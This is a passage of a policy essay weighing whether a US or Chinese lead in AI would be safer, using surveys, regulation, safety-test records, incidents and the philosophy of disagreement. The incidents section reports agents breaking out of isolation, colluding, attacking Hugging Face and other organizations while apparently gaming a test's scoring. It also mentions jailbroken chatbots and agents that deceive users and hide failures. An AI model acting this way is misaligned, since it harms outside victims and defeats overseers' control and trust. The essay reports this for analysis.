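The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington think tank, compared surveys of the public and elites in both countries and found large gaps in the character traits that Americans and Chinese saw in each other. But people who thought their own country was exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other. The surveys are old, and opinion may have changed as the rivalry grew worse. If the finding still holds, a pollster can't infer from Americans' patriotism that they fear China.

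National pride also seems to have different sources in the two countries. In parallel surveys, Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and two colleagues found that American pride rested largely on ideas and Chinese pride more on material things, according to HKU's *Faculty members* page. An American who is proud of the country's ideals already has a reason to think American power is safe for others. Pride in material success supports the conclusion that China is effective, which does not by itself make its power safe for others.

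### Whom other countries trust

Both governments claim to speak for the wider world's interests, so it matters what people elsewhere think. Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, including the United States but not China, for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). It interviewed more than 28,000 people outside the United States between January and April 2025 and asked them whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively.

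| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

Trust varied widely between countries around these medians. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that 89% of adults in India trusted their own government. Most people in Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did.

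Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found more trust in the United States on AI than in China, which gives the American side some support. But in the typical country, more people distrusted the United States on AI (48%) than trusted it, so the result doesn't show broad support for American leadership. People trusted the European Union more than either country, and not only within the EU. Nine of the 25 countries are members, but in the other 16 a median of 48% trusted the EU, still well above the American and Chinese figures.

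People's answers may have had little to do with AI. The Media Line notes that those who liked the EU, the United States or China in general also tended to trust it to regulate AI. A respondent in Nairobi probably doesn't know how Chinese and American laboratories test their models, and may be saying which country she likes. She could also trust American regulators and still prefer that nobody dominate. The survey came before China proposed WAICO and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so either country's reputation may have changed since.

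### Imagining the other side's view

People who worry about mirror images often recommend empathy, arguing that both sides would calm down if each saw how its actions looked to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In such experiments, researchers randomly assign some respondents to consider a dispute from the other country's point of view, then compare their policy preferences with everyone else's. Because the assignment is random, differences between the groups are probably due to the exercise.

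The researchers found the kind of thinking behind the security dilemma in both countries. People tended to see their own country's actions as defensive and to miss how the other side saw them. This was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

Perspective-taking changed what people wanted their governments to do, but often made them favor escalation. It could backfire when people perceived a threat to their country's identity or goals. For example, two Americans who consider chip export controls from Beijing's point of view might both recognize, perhaps correctly, that Chinese leaders feel besieged. One might then want Washington to ease the controls, while the other might want them tightened, believing that leaders who feel so besieged will do almost anything to break free.

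Simply explaining the problem doesn't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to reduce fear:

- whether weapons are recognizably defensive
- the economic ties between the two countries
- nuclear weapons, which make war too costly for either side
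- the fact that each country's fear feeds the other's

None of these prompts easily reduced people's sense of threat. The last one matters most here because it resembles telling an American audience that the Chinese have the same fears about them, so the audience may agree without feeling less afraid.

Other experiments are more encouraging. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* reports experiments in the United States with 6,292 respondents. Imagining China's or India's view modestly raised support for international cooperation, but only among people weakly attached to a party. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, reanalyses Chinese and American data. It finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism was consistently associated with hawkish views. These results needn't contradict those of Kertzer and colleagues,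 because people may respond differently to an agreement that could benefit everyone than to a rival's threat. People could see AI either way, depending on whether the discussion is about preventing accidents or about who will have the strongest weapons.

### Asking a chatbot

In 2025 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, answered the question "Which country will lead the AI race?" differently in Chinese and in English. The two answers do not measure public opinion among Chinese and English speakers.

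No stage of building a language model involves asking a representative group of people what they believe. The model first learns from huge amounts of text, and Chinese and English texts come from different writers with different assumptions. Some of the Chinese text was written under censorship, so it lacks the opinions that censors removed. Developers then train the model further to give answers they consider acceptable, and in China those answers must also suit the Party. American companies also decide how their models should handle political questions, but they have no comparable legal duty to follow the government's line.

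One pair of answers is weak evidence even about the model. The same model may answer differently when someone repeats a question or changes a word, so a fair test would need many repetitions in each language. Such a test would be worth doing because millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and answers that described each audience's own country as winning could strengthen the beliefs that surveys later record.

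### From the public to the leaders

The Chinese surveys probably don't represent the whole population. About 85% of CISS's respondents in 2024 had a college or vocational college education, a far larger share than among Chinese adults overall, and only 7% were over 60. Older people in the sample were more pessimistic about world security, so a survey with more of them might have found more fear.

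Respondents in China may also answer cautiously because they can't be sure their answers are anonymous. This caution probably inflates agreement with the government on subjects where its position is well known, such as American containment. It should matter less for a question about uncontrolled AI, because most people would not know the official position.

Even a perfect survey of the public would not show what leaders believe. This may be a smaller problem in the United States. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap in how the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their attitudes arise because elites differ from the public in their basic make-up, rather than because they know more about foreign policy. But nobody has run such experiments on the Politburo. Its members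 read secret intelligence and rose through a system that rewards loyalty to the Party, so they may see American AI quite differently from the people who answer surveys.

Public opinion can still affect how easily Chinese leaders compromise. In a 2015 experiment in China, which HKU summarizes, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested ways a leader might justify concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country and fell, especially among nationalists, if the leader backed down under American military threats. If people react similarly to concessions on AI, a Chinese leader could more easily accept limits by calling them a peaceful country's choice than by admitting that Washington had forced them.

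## Whether each country's conduct supports its claim

Few survey respondents know how Chinese and American laboratories behave. If either country is the more responsible one, its conduct should reflect that. The table compares the two countries' records in late 2026.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on frontier AI | strict rules on products and content, none yet on dangerous capabilities in general | no federal safety law, but disclosure laws in some states |
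| Developers' published safety tests | rare | common at the leading companies, with exceptions |
| Disclosure of incidents | very little | several serious cases, some of them disclosed late |
| Military use | growing, and companies can't refuse | already used in war, and companies can refuse but seldom do |
| Outside inspection | compulsory state review, mostly unpublished | voluntary testing by outsiders, some of it published |

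### Rules and promises

China regulates its AI industry more tightly than the United States does. Since 2021 it has issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that developers must register public products and pass a security assessment before launch, and that officials can demand their training data. Regulators enforce the rules. In 2026 they penalized several apps for failing to label AI-generated content, Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. Samm Sacks of New America, writing in Al Bayan, found that Chinese companies were worried about a new rule on companion chatbots meant to prevent self-harm, and that some had removed their AI agents from app stores.

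But these rules mostly concern what products do to their users. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found that a model's capabilities don't trigger any required assessment in China, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework describes the dangers of such capabilities but is only guidance. A company can therefore be penalised for an unlabelled video but has no duty to check whether its model can break into computers.

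This may change. In November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of China's main planning agency said it was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* ("China plans to issue a set of standards for managing AI"). Wang also said developers must disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. But the government had put a general AI law on its 2025 agenda and then dropped it.

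China defined dangerous capabilities in a draft list of export controls from October 2026. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that companies could not export AI that is very good at writing malicious code, escaping from a test environment or copying itself. They would need a licence to export models that have at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train or rank in the top ten on a leaderboard. The commerce ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the draft only restricts exports, even though a model that can copy itself is also dangerous within China.

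American law is limited in a different way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for companies that earn billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on disclosure. At the national level, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, as NDTV Profit reported.

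The US government can still suspend a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. The US and Chinese governments have both used export law for some of their strongest measures on frontier models.

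Companies in both countries have also made promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This policy applies the fourth premise of the democratic-lead argument, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is big enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

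Seventeen Chinese companies signed general safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models and be more open about them. But the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published frameworks explaining what they would do if a model became dangerous, so they had no pledges to pause development. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said in December 2026 that development came first and that regulators should restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed their design limits, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, which cites the South China Morning Post.

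### What developers publish about their tests

SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results published by launch.

These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. According to the news site Arab48, the researchers did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in eight sizes and published tests of only the largest would score one out of eight. The researchers also gave no comparable figure for American companies. But they found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and that finding doesn't depend on how they counted versions. OpenAI, Anthropic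 and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, graded companies from both countries on the same scale. Its seven reviewers included Zeng Yi, a leading Chinese AI safety researcher.

| Company | Overall | Plans for controlling very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
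| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |

The best American companies did clearly better than the three Chinese ones, but xAI did worse than two of them. Mistral, a French company, came last, so being based in a democracy doesn't guarantee that a company is careful. Some of the gap between the American and Chinese companies may also reflect secrecy, because the reviewers relied on public documents and a survey that only one Chinese company, Z.ai, answered.

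Chinese institutions do test models, but their published results are often vague or incomplete. In July 2025, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated nine of them medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", but most of its published results don't name the model, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also has a benchmark that covers topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but when it updated the benchmark in 2025, it published results only for hallucination, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that another state-led benchmark was in preparation in July 2026.

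Outside tests have found weak safeguards in Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American Commerce Department, found in 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. According to CNAS (2026), one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI works for one of the two rivals, but others have found similar problems. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how researchers at the China Media Project used a simple trick, which OpenAI had blocked long before, to get DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to explain how to make weapons. DeepSeek also admitted in its technical papers that its model was easier to trick than its competitors'.

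Weak safeguards matter less on less capable models. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Without safeguards, those models would therefore be more dangerous than Kimi K3, but the public gets them with safeguards on.

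### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese companies have made the problem of weak safeguards harder to fix by giving away model weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. A company that finds a serious flaw in a closed model can at least switch it off.

CNAS (2026) reports that Chinese models rose from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, and that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Meta and other American companies also release open-weight models, so the risk comes from releasing weights openly rather than from the developer's nationality, although the most capable American models are closed.

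Open weights also have safety benefits. Security teams can inspect and modify an open model for defensive work, which is one reason Chinese developers give for releasing weights, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Open weights also protect foreign users from being cut off. Someone who mainly fears criminals and accidents will therefore worry more about open weights than someone who mainly fears domination.

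China's draft export controls may reduce the supply. They exempt technology that is already public and offer "automatic licensing" for open-source AI. Colville thinks the important question is whether this licensing means only extra paperwork or real control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies already have to register such exports while the draft is under discussion.

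### Incidents and the reporting problem

The worst known AI accidents of 2026 were American. On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

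On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). To its credit, OpenAI let outside investigators examine an embarrassing failure, and they published their findings.

No Chinese laboratory seems to have disclosed anything comparable, but we can infer little from that about how many accidents there have been. If laboratories in each country had 20 serious accidents in a year, and the public learned of 12 in America and two in China, the American laboratories would seem six times as accident-prone. American journalists can investigate, employees can talk to them, and some companies volunteer bad news. A Chinese journalist who uncovered a similar accident might not be able to publish it,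 and the company would have good reason to tell only the regulator.

The problem is smaller for accidents with foreign victims. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had attacked a company in California, the company could have announced it, as Hugging Face did. The lack of such announcements is some evidence that Chinese agents haven't often caused serious harm abroad, but not strong evidence, because victims may not know who attacked them and a Chinese laboratory might not come forward as OpenAI did. Chinese companies may also have had fewer accidents because their models are less capable. Chinese agents do misbehave in tests, though, and The Indian Express mentions a Reuters report that some had deceived users and concealed their failures.

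The same caution applies to unpublished tests. SemiAnalysis stressed that finding no published result doesn't show that a company did no testing.

### Military use

The Chinese and American militaries both use AI, but more is known about American use. The Future of Life Institute reports that the United States relied heavily on AI to choose targets in its campaign against Iran. After a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that its use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Requiring a human decision is a weak safeguard if the human mostly approves what the machine suggests, a concern Ding and Jiang raised about American nuclear command.

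Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped their bans on military use.

Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in April 2026 that China's military already used AI to increase its combat power, according to The Washington Times (2026). He thought China's military valued AI for finding targets and judging an enemy's intentions. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. Remler argues that it hardly matters whether companies are willing, because no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. He admits, though, practical friction slows the military's adoption of commercial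 AI.

China hasn't fought a war with these systems, so nobody knows how carefully it would use them, or whether it would choose targets more cautiously than the United States. In September 2026 Xi and Trump repeated their countries' 2024 agreement that humans must control nuclear weapons, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which cites Reuters. Neither country can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

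### CnAISDA and outside inspection

The leading American laboratories let outsiders, including the British and American governments, test some of their models before release. They do this voluntarily and could stop. In China, state review is compulsory, but the reviewers answer to the Communist Party, focus mainly on forbidden content and publish little. Neither country lets the other inspect its laboratories.

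China has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, at least on paper. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces it to a small group of well-connected experts. China took part in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and the Chinese experts wanted one too. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and the result was a network of existing institutions rather than a single winning group.

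CnAISDA's most important members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action, humans would be "eliminated".

When Singer and colleagues wrote about CnAISDA, its main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did, and it had no apparent power to make companies do anything. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in the English name that foreigners see.

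### A hopeful and a hostile reading of China

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, gives the hopeful reading. It collects statements by Xi, other officials and scholars, and concludes that China has signalled a willingness to cooperate on AI since at least 2017. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, which would require China's cooperation. The memo is evidence against the claim that China refuses even to discuss the danger, but it contains almost nothing about what China has done.

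Singer and colleagues have better evidence because they drew on dozens of interviews. They believe that CnAISDA's experts sincerely worry about catastrophe, but that the government supports the network largely to gain a place in international discussions. They suggested watching the July 2025 conference in Shanghai for concrete commitments. WAICO followed, but it has no announced power to inspect laboratories. Sacks points to more recent signs, including a September 2026 report linked to the internet regulator that covered catastrophic loss of control and called for evaluations before release.

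Remler's *Red Lines* argues that the main dangers of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds it, and that Chinese governance is "not about safety in the Western sense" but a means of political control. He is right that control of information is central to the binding rules. But he goes too far, because the regulator's safety framework has included the risk of losing control of AI since 2024, and he quotes only the framework's political and supply-chain concerns.

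Remler also counts China's cheap models and industrial success among the threats to American security. A Chinese analyst could write a similar report about American models, citing their closed code, military contracts and government access to data. Remler sensibly wants Washington to measure what Chinese systems can do, whether or not American ones are better. Americans should apply the same standard to their own systems.

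### Courts, elections and a free press

Advocates of a democratic lead could accept all of this and still argue that the decisive difference is that Americans can vote out their president, sue their government and read about its mistakes. There is some evidence of this in the AI record. California passed its own law under a president who dislikes AI regulation, journalists questioned Amodei about the Iran strike, and a federal agency and a Senate committee opened inquiries into AI companies in September.

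Chinese courts sometimes restrain companies. Sacks mentions rulings in favour of workers who lost their jobs to AI, and a September decision by the highest court that makers and sellers of AI can be liable for harm it causes. But Chinese courts cannot overrule the Party leadership, and newspapers cannot campaign to remove it.

Chinese writers argue that American power belongs largely to companies nobody elected. The accord of September 2026 supports their argument, since the companies agreed to supervise themselves. But independent companies can also check a government, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon, and a Chinese company would find that much harder to do.

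The second reply, that the United States keeps intervening abroad, is the strongest of the three, because the people American bombs hit in Iran can't vote in American elections. The United States has also used force abroad far more often than China in recent decades. Still, China threatens Taiwan, and because it was much weaker for most of that time, its restraint is little evidence of how it would use unmatched power.

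Third, China complains that American export controls hold other countries back. This complaint is weaker now that China has proposed controls on 23 of its own AI technologies. Enrique Dans of the Center for European Policy Analysis thinks that Washington and Beijing both want influence, and that replacing one country's technological dominance with another's would hardly be a victory.

American institutions therefore protect Americans from the US government much better than they protect foreigners from it. They support Aschenbrenner's fear that a dictatorship with powerful AI could make its rule permanent at home, but they are weaker evidence that foreigners would be safe under an American lead.

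### Accidents and misuse of power

Which country has the better record depends on the type of danger. For accidents, the relevant differences are in testing, safeguards, willingness to pause and openness about failures. The leading American companies publish more tests and have better safeguards. But they also build the most capable systems, and their agents have already escaped control and attacked outsiders. Someone worried only about accidents would want American testing applied to less powerful models.

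Courts, elections and companies' freedom to refuse military work mainly help prevent the misuse of power. They do much less to prevent accidents, since voters can't stop an experiment they haven't heard of and a lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Open weights make criminals harder to stop, but they also help limit the misuse of power by making it harder for a government to cut other countries off from AI.

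Market share, cheap models, training places for poorer countries and speeches at the UN are among the most advertised differences between the countries, but they aren't evidence that a laboratory can control its systems or that a government would use them with restraint.

A free press matters for both kinds of danger. In December 2026, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, saying that strict safety rules in aviation haven't prevented innovation. But aviation became safe partly because investigators publish the cause of each crash, so every airline can learn from it.

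## Whether matching claims cancel each other as evidence

Someone can hold a firm view about which country should lead in AI simply because they trust their own side, without having compared safety reports or court rulings. An American who does this will conclude that an American lead is safer, and a Chinese person who does it may conclude the opposite. It is partly right that the two conclusions cancel out and that an outsider can ignore both, but this depends on the reasons each side gives.

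### The argument from symmetry

1. Some Americans believe that the world is safer if the United States and its allies lead in AI.
2. Some Chinese people believe, or could easily come to believe, that the world is safer if China leads.
3. These beliefs cannot both be true, though both can be false.
4. Many people on each side hold their belief mainly because they trust their own country's intentions and distrust the other's.
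5. Trusting one's own side therefore leads to a true belief in at most one of the two countries, and possibly in neither.
6. People who rely on nothing else can't tell whether they live in the country where it works.
7. So they shouldn't be confident that their own country would be the safer leader.

Both beliefs would be false if a balance of power were safest, or if any country with a large enough lead would abuse it. The third step also depends on both claims being about the safety of the world. "America is safer if America leads" and "China is safer if China leads" could easily both be true, and planners in both countries often seem to mean something like this.

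Chinese officials warn about the United States far more often than they claim that AI is safer if China leads. Those warnings don't conflict with American warnings about China either, and someone who believes both has a reason to oppose dominance by anyone.

Critics are most likely to attack the second step, since few Chinese figures say outright that the world needs China to lead. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), discusses an example from Thomas Kelly that bears on whether it matters that the Chinese counterpart actually exists. Two students in different imaginary worlds study the same arguments about a famous puzzle. In one world the experts are evenly split, while in the other they all happen to agree. Kelly thought the two students should be equally confident, because the arguments are the same. Christensen disagrees. We always know that we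 might have made a mistake, he says, but when a capable person actually reaches a different answer, it becomes more likely that we did.

If Christensen is right, a real Chinese person who believes AI is safer if China leads should trouble an American more than an imaginary one. But the fifth step doesn't depend on such people existing. Trusting your own side is a bad way to find out which country is safer if it would have led you to the opposite conclusion had you grown up in Beijing, even if nobody in Beijing reasons this way.

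### How much a claim is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how much a government's good opinion of itself should count. The invented figures used earlier to judge whether an official believed his own speech can also be applied to whether a state would be a safe leader in AI. An outsider starts at 50%, safe states call themselves safe 95% of the time, and unsafe ones do so 90% of the time. After hearing the claim, the outsider's new probability is:

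(0.50 × 0.95) ÷ (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 51.4%

Suppose instead that the state lets outsiders inspect its laboratories, and that safe states agree to this 60% of the time but unsafe ones, which have more to hide, only 20%. The same calculation gives a 75% chance that the state is safe.

| What the outsider learns | Safe states that do this | Unsafe states that do this | Chance that the state is safe |
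|---|---|---|---|
| It calls itself safe | 95% | 90% | 51.4% |
| It does not call itself safe | 5% | 10% | 33.3% |
| It accepts outside inspection | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It refuses outside inspection | 40% | 80% | 33.3% |

A government's claim that AI is safer if its own country leads is nearly worthless as evidence, because almost every government makes it. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares other people's judgements to litmus paper, which indicates acid because it turns red in acid and not in other liquids. Litmus paper that turned red in nearly every liquid would be useless as a test for acid.

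If both governments call themselves safe, the outsider's estimate for each rises from 50% to 51.4%, so the comparison between them doesn't change. The claims cancel, but little evidence is lost, because each claim raised the estimate by only 1.4 percentage points.

Repeating a claim could strengthen the evidence only if the speakers reached their views independently. With the same figures, 20 independent claims would raise the estimate to nearly 75%, about as much as one inspection would. But 20 speeches by officials who follow the same leader are closer to one claim than to 20. American executives who read each other's essays and lobby the same senators aren't fully independent either. Kelly argues more generally that agreement among many people is weaker evidence the more they have influenced each other.

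The figure for inspection depends heavily on the terms. In the example, 40% of safe states refuse, because a safe government might fear that inspectors would steal its designs. An unsafe government might agree if it could choose what the inspectors saw and send them home at any time. If half of unsafe states accepted inspection on those terms, acceptance would raise the estimate only to about 55%. Neither country has yet offered inspection on stricter terms.

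### Disagreement between equals

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to weigh the two governments' claims, but an American or Chinese analyst already has an opinion. Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over what someone with an opinion should do when an equally capable person with the same evidence disagrees.

In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga imagines two friends who watch a horse race and see different horses win. Beforehand, each thought that if they disagreed, they would be equally likely to be wrong. Elga thinks they should give both opinions equal weight. Suppose instead that one of them decides, without further information, that she is 70% likely to be right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will believe that she was right in about 70 of them and is therefore a much better judge than her friend, even though she never found out who won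 any of the races.

Analysts of Chinese–American relations can do the same with real events. Whenever the two governments dispute who provoked whom, an American analyst may slightly favor Washington's account. After ten years, she has a long list of disputes in which Beijing seems to have been wrong, and she treats it as evidence that Beijing can't be trusted with AI. Her counterpart in Beijing has a list of the same incidents with the verdicts reversed. Either list might be accurate, but if its verdicts came from the analyst favoring their own government's account, the list isn't evidence about the other country.

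Christensen reaches a similar conclusion with two watches. Mine shows 4:10 and my friend's, the same model with an equally good record, shows 4:20. I have learned that one of them is wrong, but I have no reason to trust mine just because it is mine. He adds that I may discount my friend's view only for a reason that doesn't depend on my own reasoning about the disputed question. If we split a restaurant bill and get different answers, I may point out that she had drunk more wine than I had, but I may not argue that she must be wrong because her answer differs from mine. An American strategist breaks this rule if he discounts Chinese fears on the ground that American power is obviously benign, since that is what they disagree about.

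Another of Christensen's examples fits national loyalty rather well. A friend is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school. I may discount her opinion, because otherwise sensible parents are known to overrate their children. Christensen's example has only one parent, but suppose there are two, each sure that their own child is the best. Someone who wanted to know would ask the music teacher. People in both countries probably overrate their own country for much the same reasons.

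Kelly objects that Elga's view gives the original evidence no weight once people disagree. Suppose two people study the same evidence for a claim, and one ends up 80% confident and the other 20%. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that, if the evidence supported 20%, the person who read it correctly should move as far as the person who misread it. He thinks people should follow all their evidence, including the original material and the fact that someone disagrees. If the record of courts and safety tests favours the United States, an American who has judged that record well may remain more than 50% confident in the American claim.

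But Kelly says the disagreement should still move her somewhat towards indecision. When two opposite opinions of equal strength are added to her evidence, a larger share of the total favours neither answer. Kelly had been less willing to yield in an earlier paper, *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, where he asked whether the many people who rejected his thesis gave him a good reason to doubt it, and answered no.

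Christensen gives a reason why even someone who is right should lose some confidence. A doctor works out a patient's dose, then learns that someone has given her a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She may be in the 1% who get them right, but she should still ask a colleague to check the dose before the patient takes it. If patriotism has even a slightly similar effect on people's judgements about their own country, an American with a correct view of American power has the same reason to want a second opinion.

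Asking only people in one's own capital can reinforce a shared mistake. An example Kelly raises as an objection to Elga shows how. Two colleagues both misread evidence that supports only 30% confidence in a claim. One is 70% sure of it and the other 90%. They give each other's opinions equal weight and settle on 80%, feeling that they have checked their work.

Despite these differences, none of the three philosophers thinks an opinion deserves extra weight simply because it is one's own, and Kelly explicitly agrees with Elga on this. So neither side's position supports a policymaker who trusts an American lead only because it is American.

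### Why sincerity is a poor test

People accused of favouring their own side often reply that they have examined their motives and found no bias. Psychologists have good evidence that this reply doesn't settle much. *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, reports three studies of how people see bias in themselves and others. In the first, people read short descriptions of common biases, such as judging one's own successes and failures too kindly, and rated how prone they and others were to each one. Different groups compared themselves with the average American, seminar classmates or fellow travellers at an airport, and all three groups rated themselves as less biased than the others.

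The follow-up studies are more relevant to politics. Pronin and colleagues told some people who had rated themselves better than average how a bias could have affected those ratings. These participants still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In the last study, participants took a test and explained their results in ways that flattered them. They recognized this as bias when another participant did it, but not when they did it themselves.

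Later researchers have confirmed the main result. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues registered their methods in advance and repeated two of the original experiments with 969 participants. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was about one standard deviation (with an uncertainty range of about two-thirds to one and a third), which is large for psychology. In other research, only one of 661 adults said they were more biased than the average person. If people judged themselves accurately, roughly half would have said so.

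Pronin's (2007) review of this research gives two main causes besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias, but bias mostly works without their noticing, so they find nothing. They also assume that they see the world as it is, and conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be biased. An official who searches his conscience before saying that his country can be trusted with superintelligence may therefore be honest and still have learned very little about whether he is biased.

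A perfect lie detector wouldn't solve this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98% of leaders of safe states sincerely believe their country is safe, as do 90% of leaders of unsafe states. An outsider who is 50% confident that a country is safe, and then learns that its leader sincerely believes it is, should become only about 52% confident.

These experiments studied individuals, so applying them to national loyalty is an inference, but a reasonable one, because Kertzer and colleagues found that Chinese and American people both tend to see their own country's moves as defensive. Still, a biased person's belief can be true. Neither side can use the research only against the other. An American who applied it only to Chinese diplomats would be showing the tendency Pronin and colleagues found, which is to see bias more readily in others than in oneself.

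### Why the two sides may not be equals

Elga and Christensen are writing about people who are equally well placed to judge a question, and a defender of a democratic lead can deny that Chinese and American analysts are. Elga provides a way to do so with his example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about souls, rights and many related subjects, so Ann already thinks that Beth is usually wrong about such things. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion, and Elga's view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

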